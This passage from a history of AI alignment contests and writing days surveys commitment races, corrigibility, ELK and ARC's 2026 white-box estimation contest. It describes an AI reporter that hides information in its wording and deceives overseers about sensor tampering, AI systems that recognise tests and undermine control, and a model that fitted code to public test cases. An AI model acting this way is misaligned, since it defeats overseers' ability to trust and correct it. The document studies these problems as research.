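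"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, regardless of clock time. An agent that has already worked out what its rival is committed to can only adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much, even though all of them would do better if everyone thought for longer. An AI system that can rewrite its own code could make such a commitment permanent.

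Even agents that only want to be treated fairly can end up fighting. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anybody who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. Suppose they have 100 units to divide and the first system can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 33 and the second about 67. If the first system insists on 50 and the second on 67, their demands exceed the 100 units available. They then fight, because each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share and has already committed to punishing that.

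Kokotajlo considered several objections. One was that no intelligent system would make such an obviously bad commitment. He replied that the pressure to move early means the system may commit before it is wise enough to see the problem. Another was that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that people find it hard to bind themselves and are usually vulnerable to retaliation, but an AI system might not be limited in either way. He added that people do fight when nobody keeps order. A third objection was that a system foolish enough to fall for this would fall for many other arguments for acting immediately, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it.

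He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and the post contains no model of how likely such a race is. Its strength is the bargaining example, in which no one has to be malicious or stupid. By September 2020 he had added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to think about.

Another author later proposed a compulsory waiting period during which commitments do not bind, so that each side can see what the others intend and withdraw, but admitted that this could start new races over the final decision. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, lists Kokotajlo's post among its publications and referred to it in an April 2026 research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. "Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily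 solve", a post from April 2025, takes the opposite view (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The disagreement is about whether a system becomes wise before or after it becomes able to bind itself, and nobody has settled it.

### Checking a system from the inside

Hubinger's post is about how people could check that an AI system is corrigible, meaning that it will let them correct it. Christiano had suggested training a system by searching for rare inputs that make it behave unacceptably, which requires a definition of "acceptable". He wanted a definition strict enough that a system that always met it and performed well would be safe, but not so strict that hard tasks became much harder.

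In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Hubinger, 2019), Hubinger added two conditions:

1. An overseer, meaning a person with help from AI systems, can verify without too much difficulty that a model is acceptable.
2. Training can find such a model without too much difficulty.

The first condition rules out definitions that refer only to behaviour, because nobody can test a model on every possible input. The overseer needs a mechanistic property, one that can be seen by inspecting how the model works, and Hubinger examined two candidates.

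In the first, act-based corrigibility, an agent respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to modify it. Hubinger pictured the model as containing a pointer to its own understanding of what the person wants. A pointer that is slightly off leads to the wrong goal, but people want it corrected, so an agent that begins close enough should help to correct it. This requires an agent willing to revise its own starting assumptions. People do the same when they trust a doctor's judgement about an illness more than their own and adopt the doctor's opinion.

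The other candidate is indifference. An indifferent agent does not care whether people switch it off, because its planning ignores any effect its actions have on that event. Hubinger compared this to how a sensible agent revises its beliefs to fit the world without changing the world to fit its beliefs. An overseer might be able to find such a one-way barrier inside a model, but an indifferent agent could still devise a plan, or build a helper, that lacks the barrier.

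The same kind of barrier could make an agent myopic, so that it considers only how best to answer the question in front of it. A myopic agent has no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later. Demski worried that a system that cared only about the next second would still use up the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half, and asked "how short is short enough?" Turner preferred to penalise a system for becoming more able to achieve its goal, as in his own work on impact. Hubinger replied that myopia can make some systems more useful. For example, if a model learns to predict the answers of a person who consults it, a far-sighted model might give blank replies to make the person easier to predict.

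Wei Dai, whose own work won a share of the AI Alignment Prize, questioned short-term preferences because people may fail to recognise a valuable resource, or may not notice that they have lost control because of a persuasive argument. An AI system limited to its user's understanding might also lose out to competitors without that limit. Hubinger conceded that he had no definition of act-based corrigibility he was happy with. This is a serious gap because an overseer cannot verify an undefined property. The post is better read as a specification for a future definition.

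Hubinger's two conditions still proved useful. He later referred to the post in "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI", his comparison of alignment methods. A later sequence of posts that proposes corrigibility as an AI system's only goal also refers to it.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Garrabrant's "Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You" has the highest score of any post from the first writing day. In it, he asks when the usual rules of probability apply to an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. He and Demski later explored that situation in "Embedded Agency".

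The title borrows a term from physics, where two events are space-like separated if neither can affect the other. Garrabrant imagined the world as a network of facts, with arrows from each fact to those it influences, and the agent as one point in the network. Facts that influence the agent are in its past, facts it influences are in its future, and all others are space-like separated from it. He argued that an agent observes its past and so needs no probabilities there. In his view, probability works for space-like separated facts, but the usual arguments for it fail for facts in the agent's future.

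One of those arguments is that somebody who breaks the rules could always have made better predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors, it is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving each a probability of 0.5 would have reduced the penalty to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way.

This reasoning depends on the weather staying the same when the forecast changes. Garrabrant's counterexample is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence". An agent can't assign it an accurate probability, because the probability it assigns determines whether the sentence is true. If the agent assigns 0.3, the sentence is true and the accurate probability would have been 1. If it assigns 0.8, the sentence is false and the accurate probability would have been 0.

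Commenters on the post (Garrabrant, 2018) gave everyday examples of statements whose truth depends on the speaker. Whether "I am confident" is true depends partly on whether the speaker believes it, and whether "I will go to the beach this evening" is true depends on what the speaker decides. CFAR used to teach a betting game in which the best strategy was supposedly to write down one's honest probability. A player could make that strategy fail by betting on whether the last probability written down would be under 50 per cent.

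One reader called the post "completely wrong at all levels". The reader argued that people do not know everything in their past, since detectives would then have no work, and somebody who sees a coin land under a hand does not know which side is up. The reader added that mathematicians can derive the rules of probability from logic without mentioning time, and that most future events, such as the Sun swallowing the Earth, do not depend on anybody's beliefs. The last two points do not address Garrabrant's claim, because he defined "future" by influence and not by date, which makes the fate of the Sun separate from the agent. The objection about the past was partly right. Garrabrant admitted that he could not cleanly separate the known past from the unknown. For example, somebody who watches a few flips of a biased coin does not know the bias, even though it helped to cause what they saw.

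He later returned to the connection between time and probability in a theory called finite factored sets, which he discussed in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). The theory describes possible worlds as combinations of independent factors and uses statistics to work out what comes before what. For example, two coins that each land heads 60 per cent of the time have four possible outcomes. Garrabrant's slides show that four outcomes can be split into two yes-or-no factors in three ways. The factors could be the two coins, or either coin together with whether the coins match. The right choice depends on which factors are statistically independent. The coins match 60 per cent of the time when the first lands heads but only 40 per cent when it lands tails, so matching is not independent of the first coin and must come after it.

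Judea Pearl developed the best-known method for inferring causes from statistics, but Garrabrant considered it much weaker when some variables completely determine others, as the two coins determine whether they match. Garrabrant built his own theory for such cases, which matter to an agent whose thoughts are the result of a computation.

### Blog post days at Refine

Adam Shimi used writing days again in 2022 at Refine, a three-month programme at the AI safety company Conjecture. He wanted to produce researchers with radically different approaches to alignment. Two of the five participants, Linda Linsefors and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had published during the 2018 writing day.

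Shimi spread the writing days over several weeks. *Refine's First Blog Post Day* (Shimi, 2022) collected the posts from a day in August that followed a week of reading and exercises on how science makes progress. A second day, a week later, produced fewer posts, but Shimi thought that trying to write had led even those who published nothing into interesting research. On a Monday in September he announced the third day for that Friday, and participants used the week in different ways. By then he was asking them to develop ideas quickly and worry less about clarity, so the main purpose, according to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (Shimi, 2022), was to make them seek feedback. Each day produced only a handful of posts, so readers did not face as many at once as in 2018 and 2019. Gietelink Oldenziel's post from the first day, "All the posts I will never write", reached 54 karma on LessWrong,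 compared with 13 for his post from 2018.

The participants published around 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum during the programme. *What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022) reports that all of them became more productive, some at writing and others at refining ideas. In a leaving survey, all five said the programme was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. This is weak evidence, since they had never tried the alternative.

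Shimi scored the programme at zero out of five against his original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but along fairly established lines. One was still developing a direction, one had moved towards helping the field to grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. He blamed himself for advertising only on sites where people already thought alike, and for discussing his own ideas instead of setting exercises that exposed gaps in participants' understanding of the problem. He decided against a second round, partly because other training programmes were doing well. He had also come to distrust the aim itself, because training new researchers in the hope that they would find the right approach left others to answer the hardest question, which was what it would take to solve alignment.

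## Contests on stated problems, 2019 to 2026

The organisers of these contests set the question, whereas the AI Alignment Prize and the writing days let people choose their own subjects. Christiano, for example, asked for reasons why his own approach would fail. The contests ranged from a $1,000 competition with a single judge to one with more than $150,000 in prizes and automatic scoring.

### Questions for an Oracle

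In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an Oracle, an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Even an Oracle could manipulate people through its answers, so Armstrong limited entrants to two designs. A low-bandwidth Oracle picks its answer from a short list, which leaves little room for manipulation. A counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

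Entrants posted their questions as comments. Armstrong gave the $350 prize for the counterfactual design to Wei Dai, for ideas about asking the Oracle what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. One entry of this kind asked the Oracle to predict the highest-scoring posts on the AI Alignment Forum over some future period. When the answer stays hidden, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program rewards the Oracle according to how closely it predicted them. Otherwise, people can read the predicted research straight away.

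Another entrant suggested asking the Oracle for the most useful message one could send back from a week in the future, but noticed that if a hostile AI system took over during a week when nobody saw the answer, the Oracle would be predicting a message written by that system. Armstrong announced the results in June 2020, almost a year after launching the contest, and apologised for the delay.

### The guarded diamond

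The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano, ran a much larger contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* explains the problem using the example of sensor tampering.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, watches the start of a video and predicts what the camera will show next. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the room as it was in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but the video it predicts still shows the diamond in place.

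An obvious solution is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People reward correct answers in cases they can check, but two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in those cases. A direct translator reports the information in the predictor's internal state, while a human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when that person would be wrong, and people cannot supply the right answer for training in those cases. ARC wanted a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator.

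### A contest with binding counterexamples

ARC treats this kind of research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a world where it fails. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample published so far, and up to $50,000 for a promising idea that ARC had not considered. Entrants could win without solving the problem if they forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample.

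The published counterexamples included some very unfavourable situations. The human simulator might be far simpler and faster than the direct translator, so a method that rewarded simplicity or speed would produce the wrong reporter. Tampering might also leave no trace that later checks could find. ARC accepted that such situations might never arise in practice, but it wanted a method for which nobody could think of a counterexample.

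When several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a new counterexample, which later entrants had to overcome. This gave people a reason to enter early, whereas the AI Alignment Prize had given them a reason to wait. The drawback was that the same idea could win in January and fail in February.

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award in ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, for a proposal that required the reporter to be continuous. It penalised a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. Suppose the thief raises the screen in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and falls entirely between two camera frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts,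 since nearly the same thing happened. A human simulator reports a theft for the first nine attempts, then reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth.

ARC's *ELK prize results* describes the counterexample, a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would change abruptly while a human simulator's might change more smoothly. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation does not obviously help, because small changes in the world can have abrupt effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC could not find a definition of continuity that avoided the problem.

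The most popular approach was to reward the reporter for giving answers that helped another AI system. *ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, proposed making the predictor rely on the reporter's output, on the theory that a human simulator would discard more of the information the predictor needed. A dishonest reporter can get around this by hiding useful information in its choice of words. Some entrants restricted the wording and checked the answers for consistency, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that only this more elaborate code could defeat, and honourable mentions to those that a code in the wording could defeat.

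ARC was less sure of its counterexample to another group of proposals, which compressed the predictor's state until it could be used to answer questions but no longer to work out what a person would believe. The counterexample was that a compressor might do this by simulating the person. The most straightforward compressor of this kind would have to list every possible world, and ARC did not know whether a practical one existed. This group probably came closest to withstanding ARC's objections, though doubt about the counterexample does not show that the proposals would work.

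### Results of the ELK prize

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The total was $274,000, more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize paid over four rounds. Nobody won the $50,000 maximum. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 in the first round but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. He estimated he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem. He said he had no solution that excited him but now understood ARC's report well enough to criticise it.

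One of ARC's stated purposes for the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. The contest was less successful as a search for new ideas. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that ARC had not seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals overlapped more than it had expected. The judging rule may have contributed to this, because every entrant started from the same report and the same list of failures. ARC also acknowledged making "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

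No proposal solved ELK in the worst case. ARC later described a different open problem as central to its approach: how to formalise the "presumption of independence". This means estimating a quantity by assuming its parts are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, then correcting the estimate. That work led to the estimation methods behind ARC's 2026 contest. Jacob Hilton, who won money in the first round of the ELK prize, later joined ARC and helped organise the new contest.

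### Two other prizes

In 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but the judges awarded only eleven third prizes of $5,000. In one winning task, a model had to end a famous saying with a different word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. The organisers described the tasks in a 2023 paper, *Inverse Scaling*. By then, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had tested larger models and found that performance still declined steadily on only four of the eleven tasks. On six others, it fell and then recovered as models grew.

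Also in 2022, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli non-profit led by David Manheim, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. The contest was closer to an open call, because it covered a research programme rather than a single question. Entrants had about a year, much longer than in any round of the AI Alignment Prize.

### Predicting a network without running it

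The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 set a problem that a computer could mark. Entrants wrote a program that took the weights of a neural network and predicted the average output (activation) of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. In each layer, a neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The organisers chose the weights at random instead of training the networks.

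The standard method is sampling: running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. It works on any network, but reducing the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. In the first round, one run of the network took about a million arithmetic operations, and the budget was 68 billion operations, enough for roughly 65,000 runs. The organisers kept the budget at the same number of runs in later rounds, so entrants had to find a better method than sampling that used the same amount of computation.

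The exact answer is easy to calculate in the first layer. Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs that follow the standard bell curve, with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling 10,000 inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. Deeper layers are harder because the values reaching them are correlated and no longer follow bell curves.

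Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output by cumulant propagation. Cumulants describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, up to a chosen order K, and never runs the network on an input. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate when there were four. With eight, they began to fall behind sampling at the highest order tested.

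The paper conjectures that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, n is the width and K is the order of the method. Going from 8 layers to 32 at the same width would make the upper limit on a third-order method's error 4³ = 64 times higher, while sampling would lose no accuracy as long as the budget grew with the network.

### Why ARC set this problem

ARC eventually wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many test cases may not reveal this, because a capable system might recognise that it is being tested. Rare events are also hard to sample, and 5,000 runs will almost certainly miss an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation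 as 5,695 runs. If such estimates were possible during training, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that never appeared in its training examples.

These results are for random networks, and several people on LessWrong said they would rather work on trained ones. ARC's researchers agreed that trained networks were the real goal, but argued that a trained network still contains all the messiness of a random one, with richer structure on top. Attempts to explain how a trained model works often reach a point where "a bunch of messy and complicated stuff happens", and nobody can tell whether the important part is there. If the random case was impossible, ARC wanted to find out early and abandon the project.

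ARC also had a practical reason for using random networks. With trained networks, entrants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a model that predicts the answer directly from the weights, and such a model might win without teaching anyone much. But random networks did not rule this out, since the best entries in the first round combined ARC's method with networks trained to correct its estimates. One commenter expected the errors in trained networks to have a different structure from random noise. ARC's reply is a good reason to start with random networks, but it does not show that the methods will carry over to trained ones. The paper's only test of training used very small networks, where cumulant propagation worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

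### Scoring and rounds

ARC ran the challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. A program's score on each network was its mean squared error on the last layer, multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1. Lower scores were better. For example, an error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ with about a quarter of the budget gave a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Ordinary sampling scored the same with 6,500 runs as with 65,000, because the smaller sample had ten times the squared error but used a tenth as much of the budget. A program that exceeded the budget received the score for predicting zero everywhere. AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by running the final programs on new networks, to catch any that had only adapted to the public examples.

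| Round | Opened or closed in 2026 | Width and layers | Main prizes | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Opened 28 May | 256 × 8 | None | Third-order cumulant propagation with learned corrections |
| Phase 1 | Opened 18 June | 256 × 32 | $50,000 | Variations on sampling |
| Phase 2 | Closed 17 October | 1,024 × 16 | $100,000 | Cumulant propagation far ahead of sampling |

The organisers moved to 32 layers to encourage new ideas, since ARC knew that its own method coped badly with depth. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced $50,000 on top of the $100,000 already planned, and there were smaller awards for helping other participants. ARC had let the scores decide between methods, but the extra depth mostly helped sampling, which was not the kind of method it wanted. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is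 live* (2026) explains that the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete.

ARC also set aside part of the prize money, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for the method that most improved its understanding. It said in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody could interpret.

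### What the entrants found

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the entrant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the write-ups with the help of a language model and found that many of the strongest documented entries replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. The best-known design uses 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus their opposites, for a total of 66,048 inputs. Any two directions from different sets are equally far from perpendicular, which spreads the inputs very evenly. Random sampling had more than twice the squared error of a nearly complete version of the design. Another entrant proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights could improve on the design by more than about 0.02 per cent.

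The public leader when Phase 1 closed did much better than this design, scoring about 35 times lower than ordinary sampling, but had not explained how. Two entries with even lower scores had disappeared from the table after a rescoring. Entrants had already been looking for cheating. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out a program that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely by chance. Another entrant disclosed an error in the operation counter that had roughly doubled the sampling budget. Phase 2 banned all calculation outside the counter.

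Cumulant methods did better again in Phase 2. In September, the solo entrant 504aldo published a program then ranked about tenth, along with 25 ideas that had failed, in *Everything we tried*. ARC's third-order method would have used 3.7 times the budget on these networks. 504aldo rearranged the calculation to fit the budget and added an approximation of the fourth-order cumulants that took little computation and nearly halved the error. The program scored about 200 times lower than sampling. The leader at the time, marius_binner, scored about half of what 504aldo did, roughly 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

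Publishing the program before the deadline helped competitors immediately. One reader counted 13 identical submissions from other accounts, which pleased 504aldo. Another entrant changed one constant and reduced the score by about 3.5 per cent. A third person tested the rule behind the fourth-order approximation and found that it failed in deeper layers. 504aldo had measured a different quantity, but their exchange led 504aldo to correct a mistake in the description.

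Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. ARC encouraged entrants to use language models and wanted to see how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score, but entrants had to disclose such help and mark any explanation they had not checked. According to jamesrahenry, one Phase 1 entrant used billions of tokens, the units of text that language models process, and never edited a line of code by hand. Another learned from a second model's review that GPT 5.5 had fitted a program to the public test cases. The first of these entrants suspected that so many people had arrived at similar designs because they were using similar models. If so, there may have been fewer independent attempts than entries.

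A Phase 2 entrant who asked AIcrowd about payment gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The organisers also planned a report classifying the methods and a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, provisionally on 11 and 12 December.
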